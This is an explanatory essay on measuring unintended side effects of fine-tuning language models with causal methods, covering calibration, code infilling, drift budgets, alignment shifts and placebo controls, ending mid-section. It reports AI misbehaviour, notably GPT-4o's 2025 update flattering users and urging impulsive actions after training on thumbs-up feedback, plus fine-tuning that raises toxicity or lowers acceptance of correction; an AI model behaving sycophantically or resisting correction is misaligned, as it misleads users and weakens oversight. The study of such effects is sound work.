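# Measuring the unintended side effects of fine-tuning language models with causal methods

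## Fine-tuning, its side effects, and what benchmark scores show

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, selected set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow requests, write better code, answer in a certain tone or handle legal or medical language. The training adjusts the same numerical weights that the model uses for everything else, so behaviour can also change in areas the developer never considered. Measuring these side effects requires working out whether the fine-tuning caused the change or whether it came from some other difference between the models or tests being compared.

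During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

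Post-training usually means everything that follows pretraining. Its first stage is often instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses so that the model follows requests. Training from human preferences usually comes later. People mark which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Developers who want to save memory often fine-tune through low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, an adapter of rank 16 trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. This reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

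Here, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, whatever training it has already had. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The benchmark gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's.

### Side effects and aims

A side effect of fine-tuning is a change in behaviour that the fine-tuning causes but the developer did not aim for. It may be harmful, harmless or welcome. Other definitions are based on harm. In *CapTrack*, a suite of tests for what models lose in post-training, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as any systematic drift that damages a model's capabilities, default behaviour or reliability. They also acknowledge that some drift reflects trade-offs that depend on the application. Shorter answers, for instance, will annoy some users and please others. Defining side effects by the developer's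 aim includes welcome changes and lets researchers measure a change before deciding whether it is harmful, but it requires knowing what the aim was.

Intending a change is different from foreseeing it. When a team instruction-tunes a model and it begins to answer questions, the change is both intended and foreseen. Forgetting is commonly foreseen but unintended. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) call it common knowledge among continual learning researchers that training in sequence erodes earlier abilities, and developers go ahead anyway. Other changes are plausibly neither intended nor foreseen. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on legal data, its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%, which a team adapting a model to legal work would have little reason to look for. No change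 is intended but unforeseen, since a developer can't aim at a change without having it in mind as a possible result. However, a developer who aims at something as broad as "more helpful answers" may get it in a form nobody pictured, and how that change is classified then depends on how the aim is worded.

A measurement alone cannot show whether a change was intended. Suppose a model's answers grow longer after preference training. Lambert describes fuller, warmer answers as part of what such training is for, but also lists a bias towards length among its unexpected problems, so the same increase in word count could be either. Telling which requires a statement of aims, and the developer has to write it before seeing the results, because a list written afterwards tends to include whatever turned out well.

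*InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, has a declared aim of this kind, so it can score acquisition and forgetting separately. Acquisition is the increase in confirmed correct answers, as a percentage of 512 questions on the new material. Forgetting is the average decline across five general benchmarks, counting any benchmark that improved as zero. The zero rule prevents a gain in mathematics from offsetting a loss in following instructions, but it also ignores unintended improvements, which are side effects too by the definition above.

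### Pythia and Dolly: the same accuracy, a different model

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) gives an example of a large change that does not show up in accuracy. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Databricks made its Dolly models by instruction-tuning Pythia models, so a Pythia and a Dolly of the same size share their pretraining.

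The models were given 18,366 sentences, including paraphrases, from the conclusions of medical abstracts. They classified each sentence as stating a direct causal relation, a conditional causal relation, a correlation or no relation. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each option and used the highest as the model's confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. One sorts the n answers into bins B by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

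$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{r}\frac{|B_r|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_r)-\mathrm{conf}(B_r)\bigr|$$

A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right a quarter of the time has an ECE of 0.35. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options:

$$H=-\sum_{y}P(y)\ln P(y)$$

It is zero when one option takes everything and reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, when all four options get the same.

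| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 0.131 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.363 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 0.149 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.564 | 0.53 |

In the 7B pair, calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.92 (the figure in the paper's text; its table has 0.91). Accuracy moved by only about one point, so someone who looked only at accuracy would miss these effects of instruction tuning. Both models are guessing, but Dolly is far more confident in its guesses, and the gap is even wider in the 12B pair.

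Pythia's low calibration error does not show skill, because a model that picks at random and gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated. Both models have little or no competence at this task. The study also has no Pythia model with the same amount of further training on neutral text, so it cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of more training (a section below covers the choice of such controls). Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues remark that confident answers may suit conversation, but the table does not show whether Databricks wanted them.

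Newer models that do have some skill at the test show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 0.131. The increase in calibration error varied widely, with Llama 3.1 70B going from 0.057 to 0.080 and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384. They used the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one, so these figures are not exactly comparable with Dolly's. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for seven Gemma and Qwen models on the harder MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose in three and fell in four, while calibration error rose steeply in all seven.

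Released models differ in their tuning data, and many also had preference training, so these two comparisons show the effect of whole post-training recipes. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) comes closer to isolating instruction tuning, because all its models were tuned on one instruction dataset. Their calibration on MMLU also got worse after tuning.

### Instruction tuning on code

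Fine-tuning can also improve one skill while weakening another. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in models that write code. They distinguish Flow mode, in which the programmer is already typing and the tool continues the code (completion) or fills a gap in it (infilling), from Command mode, in which the programmer describes the wanted code in words. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families on the Flow tasks.

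Fine-tuning improved code completion scores in all 14 comparisons. Every test item included a comment describing the wanted function. On the ClassEval completion test, Qwen 14B rose from 36.1% to 63.6%. DeepSeek's gains were smaller, and none of its three gains on BigCodeBench, the other completion test, was statistically significant in the paper's own test.

Infilling scores fell in 18 of 21 comparisons. On SAFIM, a set of 17,720 gaps in four programming languages, Qwen 32B fell from 69.7% to 57.4% and DeepSeek 33B from 64.3% to 11.0%. The paper's tables give conflicting results for the DeepSeek models on a third infilling test, HumanEval Infilling, so SAFIM is the firmer evidence. A fall to 11% looks too steep to come from lost programming knowledge alone. In samples of 50 failed answers from DeepSeek 6.7B on SAFIM, the share with extra or redundant code rose from 10% to 58%, so part of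 the loss came from failing to stop where the gap ends.

It is harder to say whether Command mode improved. The untuned model was never run on the instruction tasks, because those tests use a chat format made for tuned models. The available evidence comes from a tuning run done for the study, in which Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was trained with the public Magicoder recipe, first on 75,000 examples and then on 110,000. Twelve checkpoints, or versions of the model saved during training, were tested.

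After 5% of the first stage, the model solved 81.7% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and its score was the same at the end. On DS-1000, a set of data-science questions, it scored between 9% and 16% throughout the first stage, jumped to 33.2% early in the second and finished at 37.9%. Almost all of the reported 11.68% average rise on instruction tasks from the first stage to the second comes from DS-1000. Scores on the other two instruction tests fell slightly.

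Scores on the Flow tasks moved in different directions during the same run. ClassEval completion rose from 35.9% to 59.3%, while BigCodeBench completion fell from 39.7% to 27.9%, although Qwen's own tuned 7B model had improved on BigCodeBench, reaching 46.5%. Instruction tuning can therefore raise or lower completion scores, and any claim about its effect needs to name the dataset and recipe. ClassEval infilling was one to three points below the base model at all 12 checkpoints. SAFIM fell from 50.5% to 37.4% between neighbouring checkpoints, then recovered to 48.2%. With only one score per checkpoint, it is impossible to tell how much of that movement is chance, but a developer who stopped at one checkpoint instead of the next would have reported a very different side effect.

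### What a benchmark gain leaves out

Benchmark scores do not show how fine-tuning changed outcomes that nobody tested. An outcome is any measurable property of a model's answers, and a benchmark usually records only one, correctness. The legal model of Thede and colleagues became less robust across languages, while its scores on MMLU-Pro and on a standard test of instruction following barely moved (up 0.4% and 0.7%). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration gets worse in training because it goes unmeasured, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and developers who optimise for accuracy therefore reward confident guessing.

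A gain also holds only for the prompts in the test. Harmon and colleagues found that a model with extra training on code might answer a plain question about the American president and then continue with program code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem, so a benchmark that always supplies examples would largely hide it. The chat template, the markers that wrap a user's message and the model's reply, also matters. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied the template to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B without changing its weights, calibration error rose from 0.118 to 0.167. Dolly 7B was right 24.0% of the time on both original sentences and paraphrases, but its probabilities shifted far more between versions of the same sentence than Pythia 7B's did. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues measured a divergence of more than 1.0 for Dolly and about 0.13 to 0.15 for Pythia, though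 they also shuffled the answer options, and position may account for some of the divergence.

Gains and losses on individual problems cancel in the average score. In the study by Chang and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B gained 0.6 points on SAFIM, but it lost 1,696 problems it had previously solved and newly solved 1,805. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of lost answers cannot be recovered from before-and-after accuracy. Counting them requires comparing the two models question by question.

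## What the causal effect of fine-tuning is

The effect of fine-tuning on a model's behaviour is the difference between the answers the model gives and the answers it would have given without the fine-tuning. Statisticians write such comparisons with potential outcomes, a framework that *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits to Donald Rubin. Each unit in a study has one potential outcome for every treatment it could receive, and a causal effect is a difference between two of them.

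Here the natural unit is a prompt. For prompt i, Y_i(1) is the outcome under fine-tuning and Y_i(0) is the outcome without it. If the outcome is correctness, each is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect on that prompt is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), and the average effect is the mean over all n prompts:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr]$$

This is a total effect, meaning that it includes every route by which fine-tuning alters the outcome. A tuned model may do better on a history test because it recalls more, or because it has learnt to state one answer and stop, and τ adds the two together. (Splitting a total effect into direct and indirect parts takes further assumptions, which a later section covers.)

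A researcher can observe both potential outcomes of fine-tuning a language model by keeping a copy of the weights from before the fine-tuning and giving both versions of the model the same prompt. In medicine, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so the doctor has to estimate the missing outcome from other patients.

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, used this advantage to study a different treatment, adding recent price figures to the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer a Bank of England survey in the role of many different respondents, with and without those figures, and subtracted one answer from the other. They conclude that such an analysis need not rely on the potential outcomes framework. That goes a little far, because their formula is itself a difference between two potential outcomes, although they observe both instead of only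 one.

Their results also show that the outcome needs a careful definition, because the measured effect changed with the model's temperature setting. The price figures raised the model's average estimate of current inflation by 7.58 percentage points at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and by 6.71 points at temperature 1.5, where answers vary much more. Y_i therefore has to refer to a fixed way of drawing answers from the model, or to the probability of an answer instead of a single draw.

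### What stays unobserved

Running two models on the same prompts compares two particular sets of weights. Fine-tuning also involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, and the training seed is the number that fixes those random choices. Writing the outcome as Y_i(d, s), for training condition d and seed s, makes the gap visible. A team that has fine-tuned once has seen Y_i(1, s) for a single s. It can say exactly how this model differs from the base model on the test prompts. A claim about what the dataset or the recipe does concerns the average over seeds as well:

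$$\tau=\mathbb{E}_{i,s}\bigl[Y_i(1,s)-Y_i(0,s)\bigr]$$

If d = 0 means leaving the base model unchanged, Y_i(0, s) is the same for every seed, because there is no training run for the seed to affect. If it means placebo fine-tuning (further training on neutral data), the control runs have their own seeds, and Y_i(0, s) can vary with them.

With several runs and several outcomes, the result depends on whether we average across runs before or after picking the worst outcome. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* distinguishes the worst average change from the average worst change. Suppose one run lowers a model's mathematics score by ten points, another lowers its law score by ten points, and neither changes the other score. The average loss in each skill is five points, so the worst average loss is five. But the worst loss in each run is ten points, so the average worst loss is ten. A developer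 will release the model from only one run, and that model will have lost ten points in one skill.

The choice of checkpoint affects individual answers as well as the code scores described earlier. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed questions through successive checkpoints and found that models switched back and forth between right and wrong answers. Models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end.

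Other prompts are unobserved too, since users will send many that no test contains.

"Fine-tuning" also refers to many different treatments. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in experiments on prompts. A researcher who wants to know how a patient's gender affects a model's advice has to put the gender into words, and the choice of words may have an effect of its own. If different versions of a treatment produce different outcomes, its causal effect has no unique value. The paper lists three ways to respond: specify the treatment more narrowly, vary it and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over the versions is still meaningful.

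All three also apply to fine-tuning. A narrow claim must specify the data, the training method, the learning rate and the number of steps, and a broad claim needs evidence from several recipes. Thede and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, caused much less forgetting than instruction tuning. When applied after instruction tuning, it even reversed some of the forgetting. A single number therefore couldn't describe the effect of "post-training" on forgetting in those models.

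### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Fine-tuning corrects 15 of the 40 wrong answers and makes 10 of the 60 right ones wrong, so the tuned model gets 65 right. The average effect on correctness is (15 − 10)/100, a gain of 5 percentage points, even though fine-tuning changed the correctness of 25 answers.

The two scores alone are consistent with anything from 5 changed answers (none broken, 5 repaired) to 75 (35 broken, 40 repaired). A medical trial could not narrow such a range, because each group contains different patients.

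Some of the 25 changes may be luck. If the questions have several options, a model can guess right before training and wrong afterwards without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such losses from the accuracy before training, a₀, the accuracy after it, a₁, and the number of options, k:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

With four options this gives (0.40/3) × 0.35, or about 4.7 of the 10 broken answers.

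The formula assumes that a lucky guess before training is independent of an error after it. That probably undercounts luck, because the tuned model is more likely to have to guess on questions where the base model did too. Suppose the tuned model can still answer every question that the base model could answer without guessing. On the same assumption about guessing, the base model answers about 47 questions without guessing, the tuned model answers about 53, and both guess on the remaining 47. If they guess independently, the base model would be right and the tuned model wrong on 47 × ¼ × ¾, or nearly 9, of those questions. The fine-tuning would still have changed those answers in this run, but another seed would probably break a different set.

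A second outcome is how often the model agrees with a user's false claim. On a separate set of prompts that each contain such a claim, fine-tuning raises the share of answers that agree from 20% to 35%. This average effect of 15 percentage points is three times the benchmark gain. Both effects come from the same fine-tuning, but neither can be calculated from the other. Whether a 5-point gain in accuracy justifies a 15-point rise in false agreement depends on what the model is for.

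An average can also cover opposite effects on different kinds of prompt. *A Survey of Learning Causality with Data* (2018) defines the conditional average effect as the mean over units that share the same features, x:

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}_{i:\,x_i=x}\bigl[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr]$$

Suppose the 100 questions divide like this:

| Subject | Questions | Right before | Repaired | Broken | Average effect |
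|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 25 | 13 | 2 | +22 points |
| History | 50 | 35 | 2 | 8 | −12 points |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 15 | 10 | +5 points |

The 5-point gain holds for an even mix of the two subjects. For users who ask about history four times out of five, the expected effect is 0.2 × 22 − 0.8 × 12, a loss of about 5 points. Harmon and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Instruction tuning repaired many answers in mathematics but broke answers most often in questions about culture and general knowledge.

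### One number for all change

Correctness and agreement are two outcomes that somebody thought to measure. A different approach compares everything the two models might output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives output y to prompt x, and P₁(y | x) is the same probability for the tuned model, the average divergence over a set of prompts is

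$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sum_{y}P_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_0(y\mid x)}{P_1(y\mid x)}\Bigr]$$

This measure is zero when the two models give every output the same probability on those prompts, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. It is attractive for measuring side effects because nobody has to list the outcomes beforehand.

However, D does not show which way the behaviour moved. For example, a prompt might have two possible outputs, agreeing with a false claim or correcting it. If fine-tuning makes the model more sycophantic, raising the probability of agreeing from 20% to 35%, the divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65), or about 0.054. If fine-tuning makes the model less sycophantic, lowering that probability from 20% to about 9%, the divergence is the same.

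The formula also doesn't measure how important a change is. If the two outputs were the opening words "Sure" and "Certainly", with the same probabilities, the result would still be 0.054. The formula doesn't include the developer's aims either. If the team trained the model to correct false claims more often, the fall to 9% is the intended effect, but it is still fully included in D.

The order of the two models also matters, because the divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the base model gives some dangerous answer with probability 0.1% and the tuned model gives it with probability 10%. The divergence is 0.10 with the base model first, as in the formula above, and 0.37 with the tuned model first. Putting the base model first therefore makes the measure less sensitive to new behaviour of this kind, which is a drawback when looking for side effects.

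### Drift budgets

Two papers from 2026 use this divergence to limit how far a model may move during fine-tuning. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) define behavioural drift as the divergence from the base model, averaged over general prompts that need not resemble the training task. They set a drift budget, δ, before training, then minimise the task loss while keeping the drift at or below δ.

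For small updates there is a useful approximation. If Δθ is the change in the weights, then

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Some changes to the weights barely affect the outputs on general prompts, and others affect them a great deal. Once the budget fixes the distance, Yuan and colleagues argue, what remains to choose is the direction of the update.

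Their experiments illustrate how little the distance alone reveals. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 2.8 million translation pairs covering more than 100 languages, then measured translation quality, along with general ability in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They chose four pivot languages (English, Chinese, Nepali and Cebuano) and scored translation out of them and into them. These four training methods ended at similar distances from the base model:

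| Method | Divergence | Out of pivot languages | Into pivot languages | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 0.11 | −6.30 | −4.90 | −7.72 |
| Penalty on divergence (strength 0.2) | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.50 | −10.97 |
| Bottom 16 layers only | 0.10 | −9.99 | −8.75 | −3.09 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.27 | +2.27 | +0.10 |

With a divergence of about 0.1, a model could lose ten points of translation quality or gain three, and its general ability could fall by eleven points or stay the same. The divergences are approximate because Yuan and colleagues keep the base model's output layer when estimating them, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.12 is still far too small to explain such different outcomes.

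*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget to choose training examples that should improve a target skill without moving the model much on a reference set, a collection of prompts on which its behaviour should stay the same. It measures off-target drift in three ways. Predicted drift is a forecast, made with the Fisher matrix, of how far an update will move the model. Realised drift is the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on reference data not used to select examples. Behavioural drift is the change in accuracy on reference benchmarks. Across different budgets, the rank correlation between predicted and realised drift was 0.967 in a medical experiment and 0.670 in one on emotional support.

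Divergence also limits harm, because the average increase in the probability of any set of unwanted outputs is at most √(D/2). In the example of the false claim, D = 0.054 gives a limit of about 16 percentage points, and the actual rise was 15. The limit is looser for long answers, because the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. At 0.001 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 0.2, which gives a limit of 32 percentage points.

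In the medical experiment, averaged over three seeds, SAFE-DRIFT raised accuracy on the MedQA test by 0.015 and lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, by 0.038. The selection method with the largest medical gain raised MedQA accuracy by 0.039 but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.083. Tighter control of drift therefore reduced the loss of truthfulness but also cut the medical gain by more than half.

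In the emotional-support experiment, by contrast, training on empathetic dialogues raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under every selection method, by 0.064 to 0.084. This looks like a welcome side effect, since such training isn't meant to improve arithmetic. Larger drift budgets tended to go with better reference scores in this setting, whereas they went with worse ones in the medical setting.

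A reference set also limits what the measure can detect. The divergence removes the need to list outcomes, but someone still has to choose the prompts. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that if the set leaves out a behaviour worth preserving, the measured drift may understate the real drift. For example, a developer whose prompts cover only truthfulness and social bias has no guarantee that fine-tuning preserved the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

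### Fifteen aspects of behaviour at once

The alternative to one summary number is to measure many outcomes separately. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. It then tested 15 aspects of behaviour that the training was not meant to change, including refusing harmful requests, inventing facts, agreeing with the user, stereotyping, accepting correction and following format instructions.

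They compared two main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. They also ran SFT with three strengths of penalty for diverging from the starting model.

Each comparison in the table below is one measure of behaviour for one model. Elcock and colleagues counted a comparison as equivalent if a statistical test placed the change within 5 percentage points of zero. The others count as shifted or, if the data were inconclusive, as undecided. The last four rows use finer measures and only two of the models, so they are comparable with each other but not with the first two rows.

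| Training | Comparisons | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, four models | 60 | 18 | 32 | 10 | 4.96 points |
| RLVR, four models | 60 | 3 | 47 | 10 | 1.53 points |
| SFT, two models | 112 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| SFT with penalty 0.05 | 112 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 points |
| SFT with penalty 0.10 | 112 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| SFT with penalty 0.50 | 112 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 points |

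After SFT, the 60 individual changes ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points. Of these, 28 were positive and 30 negative, so changes cancel between outcomes as well as between questions. Someone who averaged all 60 into one alignment score could easily conclude that little had happened. The mean absolute change avoids this cancelling but, like the divergence, does not distinguish improvements from losses. The penalty likewise pulls the model back towards its starting point whether a change was good or bad, and Elcock and colleagues note that beneficial changes shrank along with harmful ones.

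The outcomes also moved at different times. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score had fallen 7.39 points by the first checkpoint tested and 11.83 by the last. Sycophancy got worse early in some runs and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further from where they had started.

The gap between SFT and RLVR is large, but the table compares whole training recipes, which differed in more than the training method. On mathematics, the SFT learning rate was four times the RLVR rate, and the RLVR runs included a small penalty on divergence that plain SFT lacked. Each combination of model, method and dataset also had only one seed. Each of the 60 SFT and RLVR figures averages the mathematics and programming runs, which could hide opposite changes in the two.

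Even when an outcome is named, a change in it can be mislabelled as good or bad. Elcock and colleagues define corrigibility as a model's acceptance of correction by authorised operators, but in their list of benchmarks they mark a lower acceptance rate as better. If that entry is a mistake and the scoring followed it, some changes in corrigibility have the wrong sign, though the absolute changes would be unaffected.

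### When a benchmark gain is a causal estimate

A performance metric such as accuracy can be the outcome in a causal estimate, although people sometimes contrast performance metrics with causal ones. If Y is correctness and the prompts are the questions of a benchmark, the average effect τ is the benchmark gain. When only the fine-tuning differs between the two tests, this gain is a causal estimate for one outcome and one set of prompts. A rate of false agreement measured only on the tuned model is a performance figure, and it becomes part of a causal estimate when it is compared with the rate for the model before fine-tuning.

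Comparing a base model with its tuned version isolates the effect of training only if everything else is the same. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, and used a chat template where a model had one. These choices are sensible, but the change they measure combines the effects of new weights and a new way of prompting. That measure is useful in practice for comparing the two models as each is normally used, but it may differ from the effect of training alone.

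A gain in accuracy also does not show where the improvement came from. Harmon and colleagues point out that repaired answers often reflect knowledge that the base model already had but did not produce when asked. This is an objection to interpreting the gain as new knowledge, not to the estimate as a total effect.

### The GPT-4o update

A good comparison helps little if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI learnt this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had not intended this behaviour, so it is a side effect by the definition used here.

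Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the rest keep the old one. Such tests normally assign users at random, so that apart from the model they use, the two groups differ only by chance. OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The new model did well on these outcomes and generally did well in offline evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

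This account gives no reason to doubt that the test measured users' preferences correctly. Users may well have preferred the new answers even if the model had become more sycophantic, because people can prefer agreeable answers. A larger test would only have estimated that preference more precisely. To detect the side effect, OpenAI could have given both models prompts containing false claims or reckless plans and counted how often each model went along with them.

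The ratings were also weaker evidence because the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the kind of user response it had trained the model to get. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It had already conceded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

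The update also combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have interacted to make the model sycophantic. Testing each change without the others and adding up the estimated effects gives the effect of the whole update only if the changes do not interact.

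## Choosing the model to compare against

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher has to choose a control, a model that shows the outcome without the treatment. The measured effect depends on this choice. Comparing the tuned model with the model before training captures everything the training did, while comparing it with a copy that had the same amount of training on harmless material captures only what the particular data added.

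The right control depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a tuned model mainly needs to know how it behaves differently from the model customers use now. If the company is deciding whether to discard a dataset, it needs to know whether another dataset of the same size would have caused the same trouble.

### The untouched base model

The simplest control is the base model, tested on the same prompts with the same settings. This comparison rules out the explanation that the behaviour was already present before fine-tuning.

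This comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the change. It could have been the learning rate, the number of steps, or the length, format, tone or content of the training text.

The problem is worse when researchers compare a developer's released pretrained and instruct versions of a model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) makes this comparison as part of a study of forecasting, using both versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. All four models received the first 60 steps of 100 simulated epidemics, while cases were still rising, and predicted up to 210 steps ahead. In each simulation, a public-health measure later made cases fall.

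Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with an error measure that compares the whole predicted distribution with what happened. At the longest range, the instruct model's error was at least ten times the pretrained model's on 41% of the epidemics at 70B and on 63% at 405B. Neither size showed a gap that large on any of 100 series with steady linear growth.

Merrill and colleagues explain in an appendix that comparing the two versions reveals little about any single stage of training. The difference between them combines reinforcement learning from human feedback with instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on output format. Meta's published account does not separate these stages, and Meta has not released the models in between. The paper's tables label the difference "RLHF", which Merrill and colleagues describe as shorthand for all of these stages. Their result supports the claim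 that Meta's post-training made these forecasts worse, but not the narrower claim that training on human preferences did.

Format causes a second difficulty. Pretrained models don't reliably follow a chat template or return structured answers, so the format used in the rest of the study could have put them at a disadvantage unrelated to forecasting. Merrill and colleagues therefore gave all four models the bare numbers and let them continue the sequence. This treats the models alike, but it may instead disadvantage the instruct models, because Meta tuned them for conversation. They acknowledge in the appendix that the same pattern might not appear in the structured format. Probably no format is neutral for a pair like this, so the best a researcher can do is test both versions in more than one format and see whether the conclusion changes.

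### An early warning from toxicity

A small study of toxic language, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), showed why the base model is not enough as a control. The researchers gave small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and a classifier marked each answer as toxic or not. They also trained the developers' tuned versions a little further, using low-rank adapters and a single pass through Dolly, the dataset behind the Dolly models described earlier. Dolly has about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and its makers did not intend it to contain anything toxic.

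| Model | Pretrained | Developer's tuned version | After further tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning lowered toxicity in all four families where a pretrained version was available. The extra tuning on Dolly raised it again in five of the six models. (For Llama 2, the paper's text gives a fall of 0.1 points and its table a fall of 0.5, but neither amounts to a credible change.)

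Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may have forgotten their safety training, in which case their rates should drift back towards the pretrained ones. Or they may have learnt something from Dolly, in which case all six should end up with similar rates. The rates did move closer together, from between 0.6% and 6.3% to between 5.8% and 8.8%. But the pretrained rates were also fairly close together, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Gemma 2B is weak evidence against pure forgetting, because its rate ended well above its pretrained one.

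Tuning Gemma 2B on a harmless public dataset raised its rate of toxic answers to these prompts from 1.1% to close to 9%. Suppose a company instead tuned the model on its own customer emails and found a rate of 9%. If the company compared that rate only with the base model's, the emails would look very harmful.

### Placebo fine-tuning

Placebo fine-tuning means training a control model on neutral data, to rule out the explanation that any further training of this kind would have changed the behaviour. The control has to start from the same weights as the target model and train with the same settings, including the number of steps and the learning rate. Its dataset should match the target's in size and chat format, with answers of similar length and a subject that has no bearing on the behaviour under study.

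Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs in 5% of the base model's answers, in 8% after placebo fine-tuning and in 20% after the target fine-tuning. The total effect is 15 percentage points, and the placebo divides it in two:

$$20-5=(8-5)+(20-8)$$

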